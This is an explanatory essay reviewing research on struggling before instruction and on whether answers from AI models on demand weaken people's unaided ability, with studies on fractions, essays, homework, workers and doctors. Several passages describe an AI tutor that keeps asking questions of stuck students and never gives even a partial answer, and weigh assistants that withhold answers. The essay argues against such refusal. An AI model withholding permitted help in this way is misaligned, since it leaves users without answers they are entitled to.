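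A better approach is to vary the disputed feature and assign it to students at random. Loibl, Tillema and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of contrasting cases during problem solving*, did this with 181 students aged about 14. They varied whether instruction came before or after the problem, and whether the problem used contrasting cases, which are sets of data that differ in one respect at a time so that students can see what matters. Delaying instruction alone did not improve understanding, and the contrasting cases didn't help either. Students who received instruction first were more fluent with the procedure.

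Loibl and Leuders (2025), in *Can failure be made productive also in Bayesian reasoning?*, varied a factor central to the dispute, whether the teaching built on typical student solutions. Bayesian reasoning means revising a probability in light of new evidence, such as working out how likely someone who tests positive for a disease is to have it. Loibl and Nikol Rummel had earlier found that both struggling first and building on student solutions helped students learn about variance. Among the 75 students learning Bayesian reasoning, neither made a difference. FORRT's *Knowing what you don't know makes failure productive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records this as a failed replication of the earlier study.

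The sample was so small that if the true effect of struggling first were 0.36, the comparison would detect it only about one time in three, so the null result is only weak evidence against the average. The researchers' explanation may be more useful. Their students recalled what they knew about probability but did not explore different approaches or notice what they were missing, and the wrong solutions discussed in the lesson weren't the ones they had come up with. The football problem avoided these difficulties, but Kapur and his colleagues had refined it over years, so someone who picks a new topic and simply makes students wait for instruction can't count on the same result.

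### Does it depend on what students already know?

Cognitive load theory predicts that beginners need instruction first more than anyone, and that the need fades as they learn. Supporters of Productive Failure expect struggling first to help learners at every level, especially with unfamiliar problems. *Does Instruction-First or Problem-Solving-First Depend on Learners’ Prior Knowledge?* (He, Fiorella and Lemons, 2025) tested both predictions by giving the same materials to two groups of American undergraduates.

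Students studied noncovalent interactions, the attractions between electric charges that help a protein hold its shape. In class, they had 25 minutes to look at a drawing of a protein and predict what would happen to one of these attractions if a mutation replaced one of the protein's building blocks with another. At home, they watched 26 minutes of video in which the instructor compared correct solutions with common student ideas. They were randomly assigned to watch the video either before or after the class activity.

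The first experiment involved 367 students in an introductory biology course. On test problems like the ones they had seen, students who struggled first averaged 6.3 out of 24, compared with 5.1 for those who watched the video first, an effect size of about 0.3. The second experiment involved 138 students from a biochemistry course, who had scored higher on a test of background knowledge. Here the students who watched the video first did better, averaging 10.7 against 9.5, an effect size of about 0.25. Neither experiment showed a significant difference on problems that looked quite different from the practised ones.

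The results fit neither theory well. The introductory students did better when they struggled first, contrary to cognitive load theory, and the more advanced biochemistry students did worse, which is hard to reconcile with Productive Failure. He and colleagues point out that the biochemistry students were still novices at this kind of problem, so cognitive load theory could explain why they did worse. But by that reasoning, the introductory students, who knew even less, should have needed the video first even more.

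He and colleagues suggest that the biochemistry students thought they already knew how to solve such problems, and so may have used familiar rules of thumb without noticing a gap in their knowledge. Scores on short quizzes during the video fit this idea, since struggling first was associated with higher scores among the introductory students and lower ones among the biochemistry students. The researchers call the explanation speculative, and more ordinary ones are possible. In the first experiment, a weekend gave the students who struggled first an extra day to watch the video. Within each course, prior knowledge did not change which order worked better, so the two courses may have differed in something else.

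Earlier research doesn't settle the matter. He et al. describe a middle-school physics study in which instruction first was better for novices and less so for advanced pupils, but it had only 47 participants. In a large introductory biology course, by contrast, students at all achievement levels did better with problem-solving first, and the weakest gained most. That study judged prior knowledge by midterm marks, which also depend on effort.

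Most of these studies last no more than a few days. *Problem‑solving before instruction for learning linear algebra in university mathematics* (2025) covers four years of a university course that offered students preparatory problems before the teaching. Final exam results were better in all four years than in the years before the change, by between 0.28 and 0.59. A final exam is a more demanding measure than a quiz written by the researchers, and the change took students little extra time. But there was no control group, so better-prepared intakes or easier exams could have contributed. The problems were also voluntary, so the students who did more of them and got higher marks may just have been more diligent.

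### Struggling or watching someone else struggle

Even where problem-solving first works, students may not have to produce the failed solutions themselves, although Kapur's own comparisons favoured students who invented solutions over those who studied other people's. Kapur (2017) also reports an experiment in which students made up problems about a new situation and only some went on to solve them. After the same lesson, those who had solved their problems understood the concept better.

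Christian Hartmann, Tamara van Gog and Nikol Rummel suspected that the students who studied other people's solutions had seen too little, because a finished formula doesn't show why its inventor tried it or when she began to doubt it. In *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction* (2021), they randomly assigned German students aged about 16 to three groups and analysed the results of 173 of them. One group worked on a version of the football problem for 45 minutes. Another watched a recording of a student thinking aloud as she worked on it and produced six wrong solutions. The third saw only those solutions. Everyone then had the same lesson, which compared typical wrong solutions with the correct one.

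Students who watched the recording averaged 3.0 out of 7 on understanding, compared with 2.5 for those who saw the finished attempts and 2.2 for those who tried the problem themselves. Watching was significantly better than trying, but only for students who already knew a fair amount of the background mathematics. The three groups did equally well on procedures.

The advantage of watching has not been consistent. In *Productive versus vicarious failure* (2022), the same three researchers found that students were prepared equally well by making their own attempts and by seeing another student's. Their earlier paper, *Do examples of failure effectively prepare students for learning from subsequent instruction?* (2020), reports that examples of failure prepared students effectively, but that seeing the whole process was no better than seeing only the outcome. The safest reading is that watching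 someone else fail prepares students about as well as trying and failing on their own.

Studying correct examples can also prepare students for a lesson. In *Learning by exploring*, Newman and DeCaro had 123 undergraduates explore variance before a lesson on it. Those who studied worked examples scored higher afterwards than those who had to invent a method. Ashman and colleagues cite two studies by another team that reached opposite conclusions. Worked examples prepared students better than inventing did in the earlier study, but inventing worked better in the later one, which included extra practice.

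This casts doubt on the word "struggle" in premise 1. The benefit may come from thinking about a problem, and about why some tempting answers fail, before hearing the explanation. Struggling is one way to get students to do that, but it takes more effort than watching a recording and depends on students coming up with attempts worth discussing, which some won't.

### What premise 1 can support

The evidence supports the claim that secondary school and university students learning a concept in mathematics or science tend to understand it somewhat better if they work on a suitable problem before a lesson that explains it. Careful experiments have produced conflicting results, though, and nobody can yet predict which topics and students will benefit. The claim doesn't extend to procedures or to young children, and there are too few studies of adult professionals to say much about them. Premise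 1 is therefore too strong as a claim about people and new ideas in general.

The evidence is strongest for students like the fourteen-year-old with the footballers' goals, and researchers have studied her topic the most. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, spending half an hour inventing her own measure before the lesson might raise her score on the questions about understanding by 3 or 4 points. She might gain as much from watching a classmate try.

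## What the research implies for an assistant that can answer at once

The girl's likely gain of 3 or 4 points depends on the lesson that follows her half hour of struggle. If she asks an assistant instead, there may be no lesson. So before applying the classroom research to assistants, we need to check how closely the two situations match.

| | Classroom studies | An assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the problem | A researcher or teacher | The user |
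| What a first attempt runs into | Tempting methods that fail in useful ways | Anything, including a correct answer |
| What comes after the attempt | A lesson on the standard solution | Whatever the assistant replies |
| The alternative to trying first | The same solution, taught before the problem | An immediate answer, perhaps with no practice |
| Answers within reach during the attempt | None | Other assistants and search engines |
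| The outcome at issue | Understanding of one topic, usually within days | Dependence on help over months or years |

The choice of problem matters. Kapur's three strikers had the same average and the same range, so the obvious formulas could not tell them apart. The girl's own rows (4, 4, 6, 6 and 2, 2, 8, 8) have the same average but ranges of 2 and 6. If an assistant told her to invent a measure of consistency, she would probably subtract the lowest figure from the highest, conclude correctly that the first row is more consistent, and stop, because she would have no reason to look for anything better than the range.

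An assistant could fix this by swapping her first row for 2, 5, 5, 8, which has the same average and range as 2, 2, 8, 8 but a smaller standard deviation (2.1 against 3). Choosing such a row takes some knowledge of the mistakes students make on this topic, which an assistant doesn't gain by withholding the answer. Many requests are also for things people can't work out by struggling, such as the name of a spreadsheet function.

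A bigger problem is that the students who had instruction first got an explanation, worked examples and practice, which is much more than a quick answer. The average effect of 0.36 is therefore the difference between teaching students after they try a problem and teaching them before. The classroom studies don't show how trying first compares with getting an instant answer. That gap could be larger if people learn little from such answers, or smaller if a clear explanation teaches most of what a lesson does.

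The research also provides little evidence about dependence. A test the next day can show that the girl understands standard deviation, but not whether she will always ask a chatbot to calculate it.

The finding about order does carry over to assistants. Both groups eventually learned the standard solution, so the research can support delaying an answer but not refusing one.

Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, applies the idea of order to whole mathematics degrees. Under the principle "construct before you delegate", students would learn to do a kind of work themselves before handing it to AI. Osano argues that calculators did little harm because schools taught the basics first, and because a calculator couldn't build a model or write a proof, so students still had to learn those skills. AI can attempt all of this work. Osano presents no new data and leaves open whether students must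 construct first or whether mathematics has just always been taught that way.

### Guessing before seeing the answer

Some memory experiments come closer to the assistant's situation, because people make a guess and then see the answer. Psychologists call this *pretesting*, or *errorful generation* when the guesses are wrong. *How to Make the Internet a More Effective Learning Tool* (Giebl, 2023) describes a 2009 experiment by Kornell, Hays and Bjork in which people learned 60 loosely related word pairs, such as "whale" and "mammal". They saw half the pairs for 13 seconds each. For the other half, they saw only the first word for 8 seconds while they guessed its partner, then saw the full pair for 5 seconds. They later remembered more of the pairs they had guessed at, although most of the guesses were wrong and they had spent less than half as long looking at the right answer.

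Guessing may make people curious, show them what they don't know, or bring to mind related ideas that they can connect to the answer. These explanations resemble Kapur's, but here nobody discusses why the wrong guess was wrong. That makes the result more relevant to an assistant, but it is also more modest, since remembering that "mammal" goes with "whale" is much simpler than understanding why a formula squares its distances.

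Giebl and colleagues tested the idea with web searches. In one experiment, 240 undergraduates learned some basics of a simplified programming language, such as how to check whether one student's grade was a pass. They were then asked to sort a whole group of students by grade, which required more than those basics. A random half could search the web at once and had ten minutes with what they found. The others had to work on the task for at least four minutes first, which left them six minutes with the same material. None of them solved it. But on a multiple-choice test shortly afterwards, which required using the ideas in new tasks, those who had tried first averaged 56% and those who had searched at once averaged 50%, an effect size of 0.31. Students with a little programming experience seemed to gain more than complete novices, though that difference could be due to chance.

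The attempt added no time, which is encouraging. However, whatever the students typed into the search, it took them to a page the researchers had written, which taught the missing technique through a different problem about sorting drivers' speeds into warnings, tickets and arrests. An assistant would instead have written the code for the students' own task, which involved grades. The experiment is therefore good evidence for trying a problem before reading a short lesson, but weaker evidence for trying it before getting finished work.

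Their trivia experiments were more like asking an assistant for a fact. Students used Google to answer questions such as what sailors call a six-foot depth of water (a fathom). For some questions they could search immediately, and for others they first had to spend at least five seconds guessing. In the first experiment, 62 students later recalled 44% of the hard answers when they had guessed first and 35% when they had searched at once. In the largest, with 223 students, the figures were 59% and 52%. On easy questions, guessing first made no reliable difference in the first experiment, probably because the answers came to mind anyway.

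For someone who wants to remember the answer, a gain of 7 to 9 percentage points is worth a few seconds' thought. But the test came after only ten minutes of playing Tetris, and the researchers excluded students who admitted they hadn't really tried to guess, which a company couldn't do with users who type "don't know" to get past the delay.

Most people don't guess first of their own accord. In the largest experiment, 78% of the students said they usually search straight away, even though 54% thought guessing before searching was the best way to remember an answer. They may not care about remembering most of what they look up.

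A small hint can make trying more attractive. When Vaughn and Kornell let students choose how to revise word pairs, over 80% preferred rereading to testing themselves, but 71% chose a test when they could have a few letters of the answer. Giebl found that guessing before a search still helped when students saw the first one, two or three letters. Kapur's mathematical hints didn't improve learning in the generation phase, but a few letters help someone recall a word without doing any reasoning for them.

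Storm and colleagues studied something closer to dependence. People answered eight hard trivia questions, either from memory or with the internet, and then eight easy ones using whichever they preferred. Those who had used the internet for the hard questions were 20% more likely to use it for the easy ones. Having to cross the room to use an old, very slow iPad didn't deter them. Looking things up seems to encourage more looking up, at least within one session, and inconvenience may do little to stop it.

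Delay may also give people a better idea of what they can do alone. In *Harder Than You Think*, Fisher and Oppenheimer (2021) ran eight experiments with 2,440 online workers from Mechanical Turk, using tasks that ranged from recalling facts to solving problems. People judged their own ability more accurately when outside help came after a delay, or when they had to choose to get it. This makes sense, because someone who has been stuck for a minute knows that she was stuck. But a person who types a question into an assistant has already chosen to get help, so a delay might add less there. Knowing that you can't calculate a standard deviation also doesn't teach you how to do it.

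Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, tested the effect of delaying a language model's help. They asked 97 students on a graduate data science course to write hints that would help someone fix faulty code. One group worked alone, another could see a hint from GPT-4 at any time, and a third wrote their own hint before seeing GPT-4's and revising. The third group produced the best hints and found more of the mistakes in the code than the group that worked alone, but they had finished this work with AI help. The researchers found no significant differences between the groups on the test at the end of the course, although two short assignments may be too few to produce a visible one. The delay also more than doubled the average time students spent on the first assignment.

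### Too much help and too little

Long before chatbots, designers of tutoring software had to choose how much help to give students. Koedinger and Aleven named this choice the assistance dilemma in 2007. *Assistance dilemma*, an entry from the learning research centre LearnLab, treats it as a matter of degree. The best amount of help depends on the goal and on what the student already knows, so neither the advocates of more help nor those of less are simply right.

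Much of this work used Cognitive Tutors, programs that take students through mathematics problems step by step. A student who asks for help gets a series of hints, which start out general and end by nearly giving the answer. LearnLab's *Clicking through hints* describes students who press "next" too fast to read the earlier hints, then follow the last one. Chatbot users can get the answer faster by typing "just tell me".

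One obvious remedy is to make students wait for help, and Cognitive Tutors came to include a delay before the last hint. Murray and VanLehn (2005) knew of no research on whether such delays worked, so they ran an experiment, reported in *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help*, with 60 students who were new to the calculus topics involved. For 27 of them, the software waited ten seconds before giving requested help. It also warned them about the wait and asked them to request help only if they really needed it.

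These students asked for help 7.4 times on average, compared with 22.8 times for the others, but overall they learned no more. Among students with low scores beforehand, those who had to wait gained 4.9 points out of 28 and the others 1.8, but each group had only 14 students and the difference was not statistically significant. The software also offered some help unasked, and a few students discovered that they could trigger it by repeatedly selecting a step and cancelling. A company that counted requests for help might wrongly conclude that its delay had made users more independent.

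Students can also get too little help. Researchers call practising a skill at length without mastering it *wheel-spinning*. In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in 1,260 sessions between chemistry students and an AI tutor instructed never to solve the problem. When a student first got stuck, the student's next reply was fully correct about 40% of the time, compared with 19% after six or more stuck replies in a row.

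Some of this fall is probably due to selection, since students still stuck after six replies tend to have bigger gaps in their knowledge. But the tutor's behaviour may also have contributed. After one of its prepared questions failed, students recovered 28% of the time when it asked another prepared question and 40% of the time when it addressed their error. The tutor's responses weren't randomly assigned, so this comparison is only suggestive. A fifth of the sessions ended early without reaching any calculation, and in many of these the tutor had kept asking for concepts the student couldn't supply.

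Ahtisham and colleagues also had a newer model respond to 150 moments when students were stuck. When instructed only to lead the student towards the solution without giving the answer, the model responded with a question every time and never gave even a partial answer. This suggests that a simple instruction to hold back is not enough to make an assistant a good tutor. Such an instruction rules out one bad response but gives the model no guidance on helping a student who has already failed to answer three questions.

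### When an answer works as an example

Pupils who skip to the last hint may have a good reason. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, suggested that some of them want a worked example and skip ahead because that is the quickest way to get one. If so, what they do with the example matters more than how they got it.

One study used the logs of a geometry tutor to estimate how long each pupil spent thinking about final hints, both before and after entering the answer. Among 18 pupils, those who thought longer tended to learn more, with a correlation of 0.48 (1 would be a perfect match). Total time on the software correlated with learning gains at only 0.23. Among 19 other pupils, who also had to name the theorem behind each correct answer, the correlation between thinking time and gains was 0.41. The groups were small, and conscientious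 pupils may both think longer and learn more for other reasons. Having to name theorems didn't reliably make pupils spend longer on the hints as they went on, so a compulsory "explain why" box doesn't guarantee that people will think.

Still, a worked example from an AI is a serious alternative to making people struggle. A good AI answer can show every step, and the reader can ask about any of them, which a printed example doesn't allow. Cognitive load theory would predict that beginners benefit most. But an answer like "choose the first supplier" isn't a worked example because it shows no steps, and even a full solution serves as one only once the reader has worked out why each step is there.

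After reading an answer, the reader needs to solve something alone. The experiments in which learners did better with an example first gave them a problem to solve straight afterwards, so they don't show that reading is enough. Reading can also mislead people about how much they have learned. In *Performance Expectancies Moderate the Effectiveness of More or Less Generative Activities*, pupils who studied worked examples overestimated their test scores by nearly 8 points on average, compared with about 1 point for pupils who solved problems.

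The girl, for example, would read why the standard deviations are 1 and 3, explain to herself why the distances have to be squared, then close the chat and try to find the standard deviation of 3, 5, 5, 7. If she gets about 1.4 and can say what it means, she has probably learned something from the answer. Having to reopen the chat would at least show her that she hasn't learned it yet.

### One request under four policies

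Consider the original question again. Which of the two rows is more consistent, and how can one measure it?

An assistant that answers would work out 1 and 3, show the steps and pick the first row. That is all the manager needs. The research on worked examples also supports giving the girl this answer, as long as she explains the steps and does another row by herself.

If the assistant delays, it might ask her for her own measure of spread. When she suggests the range, it could give her 2, 5, 5, 8 to compare with 2, 2, 8, 8, which has the same range, and then explain the standard deviation as a repair to her formula. Productive Failure research supports this approach, which takes perhaps half an hour. The pretesting and search experiments support a much shorter delay, in which she guesses or tries for a few minutes before getting the answer. But the evidence for a five-second guess concerns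 remembering facts, so it gives no reason to expect the deeper understanding that students get from a long attempt and a lesson about it.

An assistant giving hints might first ask how far each figure is from 5. If that didn't help, it could point out her mistake and eventually show the calculation. Research on tutoring software supports such hints, which get more specific and lead to an answer if the student stays stuck. They fit less well into the generation phase of a Productive Failure lesson.

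An assistant that withholds answers would keep asking the girl how she might measure consistency, without explaining standard deviation. Her class starts the topic tomorrow and her teacher will soon explain it, so in practice her answer is only delayed. The manager has no lesson coming, so the same reply would leave him without an answer, and none of this research supports that for someone who has nobody else to ask.

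## Whether answers on demand leave people less able on their own

An assistant that refuses to help the manager leaves him without an answer today. The argument for refusing is that ready answers leave him less able to do the work himself (premise 2). Researchers test this by letting some people use AI for a while, taking it away, and comparing their unaided performance with that of people who never had it. The AI users did worse in several of these experiments and better in others, so it matters what people in each study were using the AI to do.

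### Ten minutes with fractions

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three short experiments with a total of 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through fifteen fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. For the first twelve, one randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so participants only had to type "answer?" to get the answer. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

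The second experiment repeated this with better controls. The third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Participants answered five questions with or without the assistant, then three without it.

| Experiment | People analysed | Final problems solved, AI group and control group | Final problems skipped, AI group and control group |
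|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 307 | 57% and 73% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

The 16-point gap in the first experiment is probably too big. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions. But someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass this check by copying answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. Suppose a fifth of the remaining AI group would have failed the check without AI, and solved a quarter of the final problems. They would lower the group's average from 73% to about 63% even if the AI had harmed nobody.

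Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in the second experiment by testing everyone on three easy fraction questions before the AI group got its assistant. They also gave the control group a sidebar with the solutions to those questions and removed it when the AI group lost its assistant, in case losing part of the screen was enough to put people off. The gap shrank to 6 points, an effect size of 0.19, which is the better estimate for fractions. The effect is small, but it appeared after only about ten minutes of use.

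The evidence that people give up sooner is less consistent. Liu and colleagues emphasise persistence because people who stop trying can't learn from practice. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The AI group's solve rate was 6 percentage points lower and its skip rate 3 points higher, so about half the shortfall came from problems people tried and got wrong. The difference in skipping was clearer in the reading experiment, where the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

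These experiments don't show whether participants lost ability or interest. Some may have known how to multiply two fractions but not felt like doing it just after losing a tool that did it for them. The final problems also came immediately after the assisted ones, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

At the end of the second experiment, participants in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. So the loss seems concentrated among people who had the AI do the problems for them.

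But participants chose how to use the assistant, so this part of the evidence is only a correlation. The remaining 12% said they hadn't used it, and they solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group. An assistant they didn't use is unlikely to have made them that much better at fractions, so they were probably better to begin with, even though the groups' scores on the three easy problems didn't differ significantly. Likewise, the people who asked for answers may have been somewhat worse to begin with.

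Whenever participants in either group submitted a wrong answer, the correct solution appeared on the screen. The control group therefore got something like a delayed answer, while the AI group could get the solution before trying. This makes the experiments modest evidence for delaying answers, but no evidence for withholding them altogether.

### Learning something new

Most adults learned fractions at school, so those experiments mainly concern an old and perhaps rusty skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested new learning. They asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code) and randomly assigned some of them to use AI. On a later test without AI, those developers scored 17% lower than the others, an effect size of 0.74, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on AI and the training of elite skills. They also hadn't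 finished the task significantly faster, so it is hard to justify the lost learning by the time saved. But with only 52 people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

In a 2025 trial by André Barcaui, business undergraduates in Brazil studied a course about AI, some with unrestricted use of ChatGPT. On a retention test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored 11 percentage points lower than the other students, an effect size of 0.68. These figures come from *The word permanent isn't in the paper* (2026), a blog post that accepts the trial's result but objects to citing it as proof of permanent damage.

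The most thorough experiment with the opposite result is Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on their topic. Everyone had a short introductory text and could use the web. A randomly chosen half could also use generative AI, with ChatGPT already open on their computers. All the students then took a test without help. About a week later they came back and, again without help, took a second test and wrote another essay, neither of which they had known about in advance.

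On the first test, the students with access to AI averaged 7 points more than the control group's 56%, an effect size of 0.28. A week later they were still 4 points ahead of the control group's 50%, an effect size of 0.21. Chance could more easily explain this second result, since a difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if AI had no effect. The AI group's unaided essays were also slightly better, with similar uncertainty.

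Some of the advantage on the first test may have come from cheating. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rule against using outside help during the test, and excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the effect from 0.28 to 0.15. But no student broke the rules in the second session, so cheating there can't explain why the AI group was still ahead. The averages also include the roughly 30% of the AI group who never used the AI. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the effect on those who did was about 0.4 at first and 0.3 a week later.

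Ready access to answers may have helped these students learn because most of them used it to get explanations. In the chat logs, 56% of the AI group asked ChatGPT to explain concepts and 29% asked it to draft text. The group's share of time spent writing was about 5 percentage points lower, and its share spent reading and searching was about 4 points higher. So the AI took over some of the typing, and the students used that time to study the topic.

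The laboratory made this more likely. Both groups spent nearly all of their 35 minutes on the task, since they had little else to do. At home, a student who gets a finished essay after five minutes can go out. Contractor and Reyes point this out and don't conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall. But their result does show that people don't necessarily end up knowing less when a chatbot can give them complete answers on demand.

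They also pooled 14 other studies in which learners were given AI and later tested without it. The average effect was 0.19 in favour of AI, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. But some of those studies tested tutors designed to avoid giving solutions, so the average doesn't measure the effect of instant answers.

### Homework in a Chinese county

Outside the laboratory, students decide how to use AI and what to do with the time it saves. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied AI use under these conditions with 30 months of records on 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. In June 2025, the local education bureau asked the pupils when they had first used generative AI. About 80% had used it by then.

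Strömberg and colleagues compared how pupils' scores changed after they started using AI with how scores changed over the same months among pupils who never started. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel without AI. Within about six months, the AI users' homework scores rose by 18% of the pre-AI average, and their time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%.

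The pupils weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so something else could have caused both changes. A pupil who loses interest in school might start copying homework from a chatbot and also stop revising. But before the AI users started, their scores were almost identical to those of pupils who never used AI. Also, only five pupils had their exam scores fall by more than 20% over six months while not using AI, even though most pupils had yet to start in the first part of the period. If loss of interest were the cause, more pupils should have had such a fall without using AI.

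The size of the effect is harder to believe. A fall of 20% equalled 1.4 standard deviations, which would take a pupil from the middle of the range to about the bottom 8%. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls this "extraordinarily large". Strömberg and colleagues explain that the effect looks this large partly because each pupil's score is an average over seven to nine subjects, which varies less from pupil to pupil than a score in a single subject. Compared with the spread in a single subject, the effect is about half as large, which would still put the average pupil in the bottom quarter.

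The pattern across subjects is also odd. Pupils reported using AI most for mathematics and English, while only 30 to 40% used it in each of the other subjects. Yet exam losses were biggest in social sciences such as politics and geography, averaging 27% across AI users, compared with 17% in English. If AI only affects the subjects in which pupils use it, the minority who used it for politics must have lost far more than the average. Perhaps heavy use for mathematics weakens pupils' study habits in every subject, or pupils misreported their use. Pupils also relied on memory for when they started using AI, although teachers told them to check when they had registered for the tools.

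About 81% of the AI users seem to have had the AI do their homework. They finished faster than the fastest pupils without AI, got high homework marks, and did badly in exams. The AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams. These pupils' earlier results were no better than those of other AI users, so ability doesn't explain the difference, but diligence might.

AI users' scores took longer to fall on the entrance exams for high school and college, which cover several years of work, than on the monthly exams, which cover recent lessons. That is what one would expect if pupils failed to learn the new material but still remembered what they had learned before using AI. This suggests that the loss was mostly forgone learning, with little sign of deskilling.

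The full drops in entrance exam scores, 18% for college and 24% for high school, appeared only among pupils who had used AI for at least two years. These pupils may well have been unusual, because they must have started by June 2023, when few others in the county used AI. Doubao, later one of the most popular tools, wasn't yet available. Across all users, including recent ones, scores on both exams were about 7% lower.

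*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from another setting, where generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them. The size of the Chinese result remains doubtful, but its direction is plausible, because a pupil who copies an assignment misses the practice it was meant to provide.

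### Workers who kept some of the benefit

AI-supplied answers don't always leave workers less able on their own. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during live chats. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained most. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that the researchers also looked at periods when the assistant broke down and found that agents who had been using it kept some of their gains.

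This fits poorly with premise 2, because the assistant showed agents a good reply without waiting for them to try first, much as a worked example would. Tsipursky suggests that agents learned because they could revise the suggestion, see how the customer reacted, and apply what they had learned to the next case. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The outages are also weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and they concern one kind of work at one firm.

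The results for patent lawyers are different again. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. A trial registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, probably describes the same project. Junior and expert lawyers draft parts of patents and criticise existing drafts, with and without AI, and repeat the tasks three months later. Independent raters judge the work without knowing who had AI.

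Faster feedback may explain why beginners gain in customer support but not in patent law. A support agent finds out within a minute or two whether a reply has calmed the customer down. A junior lawyer who accepts a badly worded patent claim may not find out it was bad until an examiner rejects it, but a senior colleague can spot the weakness in the draft and also recognise a good idea in it. Other differences between the jobs could also explain the results.

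Contractor and Reyes also mention a study by Cruces and colleagues (2026), in which adults with less education kept some of their improvement when they did a follow-up task without AI. None of these studies suggests that AI reliably trains people, but they are evidence against the claim that ready answers always leave workers less able.

### Doctors who already had the skill

So far, most of the losses have been in skills or knowledge that people didn't learn. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for deskilling, the loss of existing skills, in experts performing colonoscopies at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced an AI system that helps doctors detect these growths, and the researchers examined how well the doctors did without it.

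The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study that compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before an AI system arrived and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before and 145 of 648 after, so the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true change could be small or large.

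A fall of this size would matter to patients, because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers. But it is risky to blame the AI based on a comparison between two periods. If doctors used the system for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer to find, and the detection rate in that group would have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as before. The fall remained after statistical adjustment for differences between the procedures, but adjustment can only account for differences the researchers recorded. Seasonal changes or other trends could also have contributed.

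If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost some skill in recognising adenomas, or they may just have got used to a system that pointed them out and become less watchful. Practice might restore lost skill, but a reminder to concentrate might be enough if the doctors were only less watchful. Three months of records can't show which explanation is right or whether the effect lasts.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* is a later study of the same question with a stronger design. It is a prospective trial, so the researchers planned the comparison before collecting the results, and it includes doctors with different levels of experience. It uses Norway's national quality measure, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds a polyp at least 5 mm across. Not every polyp is an adenoma, so its detection rates aren't directly comparable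 with the Polish ones.

Some evidence suggests that AI can benefit trainees. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with a detection system did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without one. But the study looked back at existing records and included only six doctors, so a single talented trainee could make a large difference. It is a reason to doubt that AI always prevents beginners from developing a skill, but it supports little beyond that.

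### Copying, experience and the timing of the test

AI had mixed effects among both experienced people and beginners. The Polish doctors were experienced and apparently got worse, while the senior patent lawyers got better. Among beginners, the support agents and trainee doctors improved, the junior lawyers didn't, and the developers learning a new library did worse.

The timing of the test doesn't explain why the results differ either. Barcaui found a loss after 45 days, and Contractor and Reyes found a probable gain after a week. Even so, later tests are more informative, because results on an immediate test can reflect annoyance at losing the tool. The fraction experiments would be stronger evidence of lost ability if the people who had used AI had also done worse the next day.

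How people used the AI fits the results better. In the Middlebury experiment, students who used ChatGPT only to explain or otherwise support their own work were still ahead of the control group on the test a week later. Those who used it only to do the work for them, a group of only about six, had submitted much better essays in the first session but had lost that advantage a week later. Contractor and Reyes found the same pattern in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, where developers who asked the AI to explain its code did better than those who delegated the work or kept asking it to fix mistakes.

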